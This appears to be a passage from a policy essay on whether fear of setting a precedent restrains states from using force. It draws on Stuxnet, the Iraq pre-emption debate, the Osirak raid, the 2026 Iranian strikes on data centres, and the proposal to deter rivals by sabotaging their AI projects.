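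Fear of setting a precedent may not have decided the US debate in 2011 over a cyberattack on Libya's air defences. *U.S. cyberweapons had been considered to disrupt Gaddafi's air defenses* (Nakashima, Washington Post, 2011) reports that the debate ended when it became clear that a cyberattack could not work in time. *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (AFP, 2011) quotes a defence official as saying that the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger". Both reports also say that the proposal failed before it reached the top of the White House, so the president never had to weigh the risk of Russian or Chinese imitation against the safety of US pilots.

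The raid that killed Osama bin Laden that May is slightly better evidence. Planners suggested a much narrower cyberattack to stop Pakistani radars from spotting the American helicopters. Officials again rejected the idea, and the commandos instead flew in helicopters designed to evade radar. The government had been preparing the raid for months, so lack of time is a less obvious explanation for the refusal, although officials might still have wanted to keep their techniques secret.

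In both cases the worry was about setting a precedent for using the weapon. The Security Council had authorised "all necessary measures" in Libya, which covered hacking a radar about as well as bombing it. A cyberattack on Libya would therefore have given Russian lawyers little help in defending one that the Council had not authorised. But Russian generals might still have concluded that such attacks were now normal, and Russian diplomats could have cited the Libyan case whenever Washington complained.

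### Whether Russia and China needed encouragement

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, objected the morning after the story appeared. In *Quick Thoughts on the USG's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya* (Goldsmith, 2011), he called the officials' assumption prudent but possibly misplaced. He doubted that Russia and China needed encouragement, or that American restraint would hold them back. He thought they might later cite an American cyberattack on Libya as an excuse, but that this would probably be a pretext, since they might have attacked anyway.

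Goldsmith also thought others had already broken the taboo. His examples included the Stuxnet worm in Iran, Russia's attacks on Georgian websites in 2008, and a reported Israeli cyberattack on Syrian air defences during the 2007 reactor raid. The Israeli example is especially close because the target was also an air defence system.

Goldsmith's examples are less conclusive than they look, because the governments responsible had not openly admitted most of them. A cyberattack at the start of a publicly announced war would have been harder to deny, and Schmitt and Shanker described the American choice as whether to cross the threshold into overt cyberattacks. If there is a separate taboo against open use, Stuxnet had not broken it. Goldsmith's doubt about the value of restraint is harder to answer, because a government that holds back in secret sets no example. Russia and China learned of the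 American decision to hold back only because officials told a newspaper seven months later.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel had been attacking the computers at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, since Bush's presidency. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (June 2012), Sanger reported that Barack Obama had ordered increasingly sophisticated attacks from his first months in office. The attacks eventually destroyed as many as 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

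*Cyber-Attacks and Secrecy* (Waxman, 2012) highlights a paragraph in which participants in White House meetings recalled that Obama knew he was taking the United States into new territory with each cyberattack, as earlier presidents had with atomic weapons and drones. He repeatedly expressed concern that if the United States acknowledged even careful use of cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use this to justify their own attacks.

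Obama's recorded concern was about admitting the attacks. He had a chance to stop them in the summer of 2010, after a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz and spread around the world. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*, he asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and that it was still causing them trouble. He decided to continue. His aides said he believed he had little choice, because the alternative could be a nuclear-armed Iran.

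An admission would also have given Iran more reason to retaliate, so fear of precedent may have supported a decision that Obama would have made anyway. The secret did not last long. Ralph Langner, a German security expert, publicly identified Stuxnet as a weapon in September 2010 and soon named the United States as a likely source. Waxman, a former State Department official, thought it remarkable that people who had heard the president's warnings then described the operation to a reporter.

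Refusing to admit the Stuxnet attack could make it harder for other states to cite as a precedent, but would not make the worm harder to copy. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, pointed out that nobody can examine a bomb after it explodes, whereas anyone who finds malicious code can see how it works. The programming error had supplied the copy of Stuxnet that a state or criminal group needed to imitate it.

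The United States also planned a much larger cyberattack. Sanger and Mazzetti (2016), in *U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed*, describe Nitro Zeus, a plan from Obama's early years to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. The government shelved it after the nuclear deal with Iran. The plan suggests that officials had no settled objection to hacking air defences, though planning an attack is not the same as ordering one. One official told Schmitt and Shanker that cyberweapons were like a Ferrari that stays in the garage except for "the big race".

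Obama's rejection of a cyberattack on Syria might be a case of complete restraint. In 2011 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency prepared an attack to "essentially turn the lights out for Assad", according to EPIC's *Offensive Cyber Operations and America's Grand Strategy Mistake* (2014). The New York Times suggested that Obama may have doubted its usefulness, feared retaliation or been influenced by the wider debate about cyberweapons. But he also rejected conventional strikes on Syria, so worry about a new kind of weapon cannot be the whole explanation.

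### The debate before the Iraq war

In June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at the US military academy at West Point that the country must be ready for pre-emptive action. His National Security Strategy made this official doctrine in September. Michael Schmitt's *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003) quotes the strategy's main legal claim, "We must adapt the concept of imminent threat", and its conclusion that the United States might have to strike even if it did not know when or where an enemy would attack. The administration called the doctrine pre-emption, but it also covered preventive strikes.

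Critics asked at once who else might use the doctrine. In August, a summary of the debate by The Washington Institute (2002) listed "dangerous precedent" first among the opponents' arguments. Schmitt mentions a fear that the doctrine would legitimise pre-emption between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. The administration evidently saw the danger too, because the strategy warned nations not to "use preemption as a pretext for aggression".

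The best-known warning came from Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. On 26 September he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it could not be in America's interest to let all countries claim an "unfettered right of preemption" against whatever they chose to call a threat. In the same testimony (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-798*), he nevertheless argued for authorising war. Iraq had broken UN resolutions requiring it to disarm, and Kissinger thought that enforcing them did not require "a universal principle". He wanted the United States to lead a separate discussion of when pre-emption was acceptable.

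Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under Bill Clinton, took a similar position at the same hearing, though she was much less eager for war. She questioned whether it was wise to publish such language in the strategy, and said it helped those who accused the United States of ignoring international norms. She also said Congress should authorize Bush to use force. Both objected more to the doctrine than to a possible war.

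Senators discussed the precedent in more detail on 7 October. According to the Congressional Record (2002), Edward Kennedy said that the doctrine would give countries "from Russia to India to Pakistan" an excuse to break the rules and could increase the risk of conflict between Russia and Georgia or China and Taiwan. Arlen Specter, a Republican, worried that China might cite an American war without UN approval to justify attacking Taiwan, and that the precedent might still matter when the United States was no longer the dominant power. Specter had not yet decided whether Congress should require UN approval before going to war.

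Four days later Kennedy voted against authorising the war, while Specter and 76 other senators voted for it. In the House, Delahunt (2002), a Massachusetts Democrat who also voted no, said that a great power must sometimes refrain from acting "so as not to set a dangerous precedent that others might follow". Concern about precedent may have influenced the opponents, but Kennedy had other objections, including that the administration had not shown an imminent threat.

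The government's lawyers still kept self-defence as one possible justification. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (U.S. Department of Justice, 23 October 2002) concluded that the war would be lawful either because the Security Council had authorised it or as anticipatory self-defence. But when the invasion began in March 2003, Washington's formal case rested mainly on the Council's resolutions. This was close to what Kissinger had recommended, but fear of imitators is not the only explanation. The administration had already found that France and other governments would not accept preventive self-defence, and it needed an argument that its allies could share.

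The United States changed its argument for one war but kept the doctrine of pre-emption. In *The Rules on Preventive Force*, Kissinger observed in 2006 that Bush's second strategy repeated the commitment to pre-emption in exactly the same words. A rival could therefore still quote the American strategy. Kissinger warned again that if each nation defined this right for itself, the result would be "international chaos, not order".

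### Whether to bomb China's nuclear programme

Forty years earlier the United States had considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. President John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled him thinking aloud that it would not be too hard to send "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used declassified documents to show that officials had drawn up contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

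In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air strikes and even a nuclear weapon. In a covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign a treaty and then ignore it, or retaliate and start a wider war, and that the United States would struggle to justify an attack to international opinion. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation would greatly improve the prospects, but Moscow refused every approach.

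Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then questioned whether the attack was necessary. By late 1963 he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his advice that "present policies require no change", and reports that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably. Lyndon Johnson, who had become president after Kennedy's assassination, also faced an election in 1964 and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, less than three weeks before the vote.

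In their summary of these events, Burr and Richelson do not give fear of setting a precedent as a reason for restraint. The closest reason is LeMay's point about international opinion, but a government can worry about condemnation without expecting anyone to copy it. Avoiding a war with China would have been reason enough for Kennedy to want an anonymous aircraft, so his wish for one need not have been an early version of Obama's silence over Stuxnet.

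The same officials did worry about setting an example when they discussed the spread of nuclear weapons. CIA analysts expected a Chinese or Israeli bomb to lead other countries to build their own. In 1961 another State Department official, George McGhee, suggested encouraging and perhaps helping India to test a bomb before China did. Rusk blocked even a quiet approach to the Indians, because helping one country to get the bomb "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit". This is a fairly clear case of an official stopping a policy because of where it might lead, though the policy was to share technology rather than to use force.

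In a 2002 speech, Senator Edward Kennedy briefly described other preventive wars that American leaders had rejected. Harry Truman ruled out attacking the Soviet Union in 1950 as contrary to American tradition. Dwight Eisenhower stressed the burden of occupying and rebuilding a defeated country. Robert Kennedy, the senator's brother, opposed a surprise attack on Cuba in 1962 as a "Pearl Harbor in reverse". Edward Kennedy was arguing that other states would copy a preventive war, but he quoted no president who had feared this, even though such a quotation would have supported his case.

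### What the worry changes

These cases fit the hypothesis that fear of precedent affects the choice of weapon, the publicity and the legal argument more often than the decision to use force. It may have contributed to the change of weapon in Libya, it gave Obama a reason not to admit Stuxnet, and it led Kissinger to propose a narrower case for invading Iraq. During the Cuban quarantine, American officials also worried about how Moscow might use their legal case, but they published it anyway. In 2008 Western governments recognised Kosovo despite Russia's warnings, relying on disclaimers to limit the precedent.

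A government can usually change its weapon or its wording without giving up what it wants. Cancelling an attack means accepting a danger now, such as an Iranian bomb, to avoid imitation that may never happen and would be a later government's problem. Officials also cannot be sure that restraint will achieve anything, as Goldsmith argued. But the substitute weapon can be more dangerous, as in Libya, where bombing instead of using a cyberattack put pilots and people near the radar sites at greater risk.

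Fear of setting a precedent probably also restrains a government most when it is unusually vulnerable to the kind of attack it is considering. The United States depends heavily on computers, and its officials could easily imagine a Russian or Chinese cyberattack on its computers. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, compared Stuxnet to living in a glass house and deciding to "invent rocks". Few Americans in 2011 expected anyone to bomb US air defences, so bombing Libya's did not raise the same fear.

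### Why restraint is hard to find

The evidence favours the hypothesis partly because attacks become public more often than rejected proposals do. An attack leaves wreckage, prompts letters to the Security Council and leads journalists to ask who ordered it. A proposal that a lawyer or general rejects at an early meeting may leave only a memorandum in a classified file, and an option that everyone considers unthinkable may never be proposed. Fear of precedent could stop many attacks at those stages without appearing in any account of a president's decisions.

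The surviving explanations are not entirely reliable either. Officials may prefer to tell reporters that they were protecting an international norm rather than admit that their weapon was not ready. Anonymous sources made the Libyan debate public, and they disagreed about how serious the proposal had been. An official who did fear Russian imitation might also keep quiet to avoid revealing what the United States could do.

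Convincing evidence would be a document written before the decision, in which officials expected an attack to succeed and thought its other drawbacks acceptable, but rejected all uses of force because others would copy it. None of these American cases has produced anything close to that. Documents from other countries are even harder to obtain. China's abandoned plan to kill Naw Kham with a drone is known because an official chose to describe it to a newspaper. Even in the United States, Foster's recollection of Kennedy's anonymous aircraft remained classified for thirty years.

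## Attacks on nuclear plants and data centres, and what followed

Another way to look for an example's influence is to trace what followed an early, well-known attack on one kind of target. For nuclear sites, the obvious starting point is Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. For commercial data centres, it is Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in March 2026, so there is less than a year of later events to examine.

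### Osirak and Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its nuclear sites.

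Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that his country had acted in self-defence. He argued that Article 51 preserved an older and wider right, under which a state need not wait for a nuclear attack before responding. He pointed out that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948.

On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and told Israel not to repeat it. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called the attack a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. Even the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted to condemn the raid, so Israel's claim fell well short of the acceptance that *Nicaragua* requires.

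But the United States objected to Israel's attack only on narrow grounds. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, had kept sanctions out of the resolution. She said her government thought Israel had violated the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means. By that reasoning, an attack could be lawful if the state had exhausted them first. Washington delayed the delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months, and Israel never paid Iraq any compensation.

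Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, told American television that the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". His successors followed it, bombing a Syrian reactor in 2007, without giving a legal reason, and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Israel followed its own example more plainly than any other state did, as was also true of the United States in Panama and Venezuela.

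Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

### Later attacks on nuclear sites

Osirak was not the first nuclear site that anyone attacked. Allied saboteurs and bombers struck a Norwegian heavy-water plant that served Germany's nuclear research in the Second World War, and Iranian aircraft slightly damaged Osirak itself in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq war. Israel's raid was new because the two countries were not actually fighting at the time. These are the main air and missile attacks since 1980:

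| Date | Attacker | Target | Fighting already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak, Iraq | Yes |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak, Iraq | No |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Unfinished reactors at Bushehr, Iran | Yes |
| January–February 1991 | US-led coalition | Several Iraqi nuclear sites | Yes |
| February 1991 | Iraq | Area of the Dimona reactor, Israel | Yes |
| September 2007 | Israel | Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | No |
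| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Disputed |
| July 2026 | United States, according to Iran | Unfinished plant at Darkhovin, Iran | Yes |

(Stuxnet damaged Natanz too, but without bombs. Russia's seizure of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station in 2022 was a different sort of attack, since its troops wanted the plant intact.)

Most of these attacks can be explained without a precedent. Iraq bombed Bushehr after losing Osirak, but it was fighting a long war in which Iran had been the first to bomb a reactor. The coalition that attacked Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 had the Security Council's authority to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary at the time, later thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making the coalition's job easier. Cheney was praising the attack on Osirak, which the United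 States had voted to condemn, but he was not making a legal claim.

The best statistical evidence comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, which covers 1941 to 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, when the two had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three factors concern how threatening one state looks to another, and would matter just as much without a precedent such as the bombing of Osirak.

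Unlike most databases of wars, this one includes some attacks that governments planned and then abandoned. It is still not enough to show whether states copy each other, because there are few cases, the same pairs of enemies recur, and a government that feels threatened by a rival's reactor may also be the one most interested in how Israel destroyed Iraq's.

Neither Israel nor the United States based its legal case for bombing Iran in June 2025 on Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel began bombing on 13 June and said that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, since Iran had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Washington told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. Citing the 1981 raid would have helped either government little in law, because the Council had unanimously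 condemned it in Resolution 487. Iranian diplomats did cite that resolution, which had become a more useful legal precedent than the raid.

Iran tried again after the reported strike on Darkhovin. Xinhua's *Construction site in SW Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant attacked* (2026) reported a statement by Iran's atomic energy organisation that American projectiles had hit the site on 19 July, in violation of international law. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry called on the IAEA to condemn the attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). Iran could cite a 1990 resolution of the agency's General Conference against attacks on peaceful nuclear installations, which expressly covered those under construction, although such resolutions do not bind states.

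### The agreement between India and Pakistan

The Osirak raid worried Pakistan, which was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Press reports in the early 1980s said that India was considering a similar attack, and Pakistanis feared that Israel might help. India had reason to hesitate, since Pakistan could retaliate by bombing Indian reactors, including those at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay. Bombing a working reactor there could spread radioactive material through the city.

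Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, agreed informally in December 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites. A large Indian military exercise brought the two armies close to war a year later. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed a formal agreement, which came into force in January 1991.

Under the agreement, each side promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of every site the agreement covers. They do not publish the lists, and nobody inspects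 the sites to check that the lists are complete.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every year since 1992, through the 1999 Kargil war and several later crises. The agreement's hardest test came in May 2025, when India bombed targets across Pakistan, including airbases, and Pakistan struck back. Rumours spread that India had hit the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha airbase, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The agreement therefore seems to have held, although outsiders do not know whether anything in those hills is on Pakistan's list. The two governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026.

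Mutual fear probably did more than the agreement to protect these sites. Both countries now have nuclear weapons and would see the danger of bombing each other's sites even without a treaty. But the agreement gives each side a list of places to avoid, which helps pilots and planners who want to attack an airbase without starting a nuclear crisis. Here, one state's attack also led others to seek protection from an imitator.

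### The order of events in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, that morning. Other accounts date some or all of these events to 2 March. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage late that day, which may explain the later date.

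American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* attributes this report to a nonprofit group, Holistic Resilience. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers) and *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) both describe the bombing as a response to the Amazon strikes, but neither explains the basis for that claim. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, says one of the sites had reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the attackers might have bombed it even without the Amazon strikes.

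On this evidence Iran was the first to strike data centres, in a war the United States and Israel had started. It therefore could not have cited the Tehran strikes to defend its own. Iranian state television instead gave a military reason, saying the Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

Iran came closer to citing its enemies' example on 11 March, after a missile destroyed a Bank Sepah building in Tehran. *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (Iran International, 2026) describes the building as the bank's digital security centre, while *Bank data center targeted in Iran; concerns rise over retaliation against banks* (w.media, 2026) calls it the bank's data centre. The bank reportedly pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Iran's military command said the enemy had "given us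 free rein to target economic centres and banks" (AFP, *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region*, 2026). Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, published a list of about thirty sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies, and argued that Iran's range of legitimate targets grew as the war spread to infrastructure.

Iran was complaining about a strike on a bank, though, and its military command did not mention data centres. Iran does not seem to have cited the strikes of 5 March. It also based its argument on retaliation by a country under attack, and did not claim a right that other states could use.

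At the end of March, Iran threatened eighteen American companies by name. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), it announced on 2 April that it had struck an Oracle site in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) dates the Bahrain strike to the day before. (CNN's David Goldman gives 30 April for the first attack on Amazon in Bahrain, but Amazon had reported damage there eight weeks earlier.)

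In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war, but President Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over on 9 July. The conflict monitor ACLED, cited by ICT Business, recorded strikes on 18 and 21 July on one Bahraini site that hosts Amazon equipment, and on 24 July on another. Satellite images showed damage at both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. In September, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV claimed in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) that the Gulf sites were beyond repair.

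Iran gave two reasons for the attack of 21 July. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reports that the Guards called it an answer to the bombing of the Darkhovin nuclear site. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* reports that Iran said it struck because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. If ACLED's dates are right, Iran had already hit the same site on 18 July, the day before the Darkhovin strike, so retaliation for Darkhovin cannot be the whole explanation. Still, by the Guards' account, Iran answered an attack on a nuclear plant by bombing a data centre, which shows that retaliation need not hit the same kind of target.

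### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, sets out the two conditions an object must meet to qualify. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

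A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI software for an army easily meets the first condition. A contract between its owner and the military is not enough, because the building itself must serve the armed forces or be due to. Nobody has shown publicly that the Amazon sites in the Gulf met this condition. The United States generally requires its cloud providers to keep government data inside the country or on military bases, unless an official authorises an exception. It might still have used the Gulf sites to run AI, since computing close to the fighting reduces delays, but that is speculation.

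Iran weakened its legal position by saying that it attacked the data centres to identify their role. An attacker must decide before firing whether a target is military, and if in doubt must treat it as civilian, so it may not attack a site to find out what the site is used for. Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also made a better argument, that American forces had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, but Iran needed evidence of this before it attacked.

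Lawyers disagree about attacks on buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. In the American and Israeli view, military use makes the whole building a target, and the attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The view held by Iran's enemies would therefore help it most. Moffet and Travers, who are stricter than either, consider attacks on data centres generally unlawful because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They think Iran's strikes were probably war crimes.

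The same test applies to sites that train AI models. The Intercept asked about an Amazon data centre in Indiana used to help build Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, replied that past training would not make the site a target, but that it could become one if it were still being used to refine a model that the military was using in its operations.

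### Why a wartime strike is weak support for a peacetime one

These rules govern what a state may attack during a war. As with the killing of Khamenei, a lawful target does not make the war lawful. Klonowska and Schmitt expressly leave aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the UAE and Bahrain, because the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim equally. A lawyer could therefore conclude that Iran's choice of target was lawful but its use of force was not, or the reverse.

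A government planning a preventive strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime needs a justification under Article 51 for using force before an armed attack has occurred. Israel claimed such a justification in 1981, and the Security Council rejected it. Showing that the data centre is a military objective is not enough, because warships and barracks are military objectives too, and no state may bomb another's simply because they exist. Iran's strikes on Amazon and the reported American and Israeli strikes in Tehran do not strengthen the legal case for striking first, since all of them took place after the war had begun.

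The distinction depends on a clear line between war and peace, which attackers like to blur. In 1981 Israel mentioned a state of war with Iraq, although the two had not fought for years, and in 2025 it relied on an existing conflict with Iran. A state that had suffered cyberattacks or skirmishes might similarly say that its war had already started, then cite the events of 2026 to defend its choice of target. Other governments would have to challenge the claim that there was a war as well as the comparison between data centres.

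### Whether a barrier has fallen

*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the March strikes the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. The word "commercial" matters because Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile attack on Ukraine had targeted a government data centre. SMEX thinks the March strikes could set "a dangerous new precedent".

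Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, doubts that the nature of war has changed much. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Data centres are large, fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit two of them because they were easy targets. Murphy still expects data centres to be targets in future wars, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the March 2026 attacks made them targets or showed that they already were.

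Murphy's explanation fits the first strikes well but the later ones less well. Iran published a list of technology companies, which a government hitting whatever it can reach does not need to do, and it returned to Amazon's sites in Bahrain in April and July. By then it had chosen data centres as a class of target. It could also see that attacks on them cost little and caused expensive losses. SMEX reports that one British operator, Pure DC, paused all investment in the region after damage to a site in the UAE, and Goldman found insurers reluctant to cover new projects.

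All of these attacks took place in one war, and the states fighting it had many other reasons to attack each other. The attacks show that data centres are now wartime targets, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb one in peacetime. The nuclear record suggests that it may take a long time to find out. After Israel bombed Osirak, twenty-six years passed before it bombed another reactor outside a war, and no other state did so in the meantime.

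## Would striking a rival's AI data centres license strikes on one's own?

Iran bombed Amazon's data centres during a war, but since 2025 strategists have debated whether governments should threaten a rival's AI projects in peacetime to stop the rival from gaining an overwhelming lead. A government that carried out such a threat would be claiming a right that others could cite to justify striking its own data centres, and the United States has far more of those than any other country.

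### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

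Hendrycks and colleagues' argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it and kept control might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. In both cases the rivals' survival would be at stake, so they would disable the project before it was finished. States that expect this will not try to race ahead. The warning sign Hendrycks and colleagues stress most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

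The possible responses escalate from spying to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and then wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They present MAIM partly as a description of the great powers' current position and partly as a policy. Under the policy, governments would tell each other what would provoke them, allow inspections, and build large, unfortified data centres far from cities.

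In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a determined rival might race anyway, because giving up its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged. Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress is gradual and offers no unmistakable event, like a missile launch, for a rival to respond to. The victim could also deter the sabotage. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that governments cannot see each other's progress well enough. American officials might mistake a large Chinese cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real bid that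 depended on a new algorithm.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A government with poor intelligence and a frightening rival might attack even if no one had written a theory of deterrence. They also denied that a threat needs an exact threshold, and thought that threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods even if it kept developing AI. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that MAIM would be unstable, but it doesn't address precedent. A government that sabotages a rival in a panic leaves the law roughly unchanged, whereas under MAIM governments would say in advance that such sabotage is justified.

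In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, an American think tank, proposed an alternative that does not depend on a right to strike a rival's data centres. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

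### The claim without the names

A peacetime strike on a rival's data centre would use force before any armed attack had occurred. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, counts the legality of such force among the most contested questions in this area of law. Lawyers who allow it usually require an attack to be imminent. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

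Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But the UN Charter's test for self-defence is an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the rules on force for covering only how wars begin and how states fight them, and neglecting peacetime military preparations. That may be a defect in the law, but it does not give states a right to bomb a rival for preparing weapons. Even announcing a policy of such strikes might be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be.

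The attacker would therefore need something like the "novel right" described in *Nicaragua*. If the United States bombed data centres in China, it might say:

> The United States may destroy AI data centres in China because China is close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the United States, or that China could not control. China has refused to stop, and if the United States waits, it will no longer be able to defend itself.

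Other governments would judge this as a rule, and a rule has no names in it:

> A state may destroy AI data centres in another state if the other state is close to building an AI system that it could not control or that would let it dominate the first state, the other state has refused to stop, and waiting would leave the first state unable to defend itself.

Many governments could use that rule. The claims below are hypothetical.

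| State making the claim | Where it would strike | What it would say |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States | American companies are ahead and intend to automate AI research. |
| Russia | United States or China | Russia cannot catch up, and whoever wins will dominate it. |
| Pakistan | India | Indian AI would upset the military balance between them. |
| Iran | United Arab Emirates | The Emirates host computers that serve Iran's enemies. |
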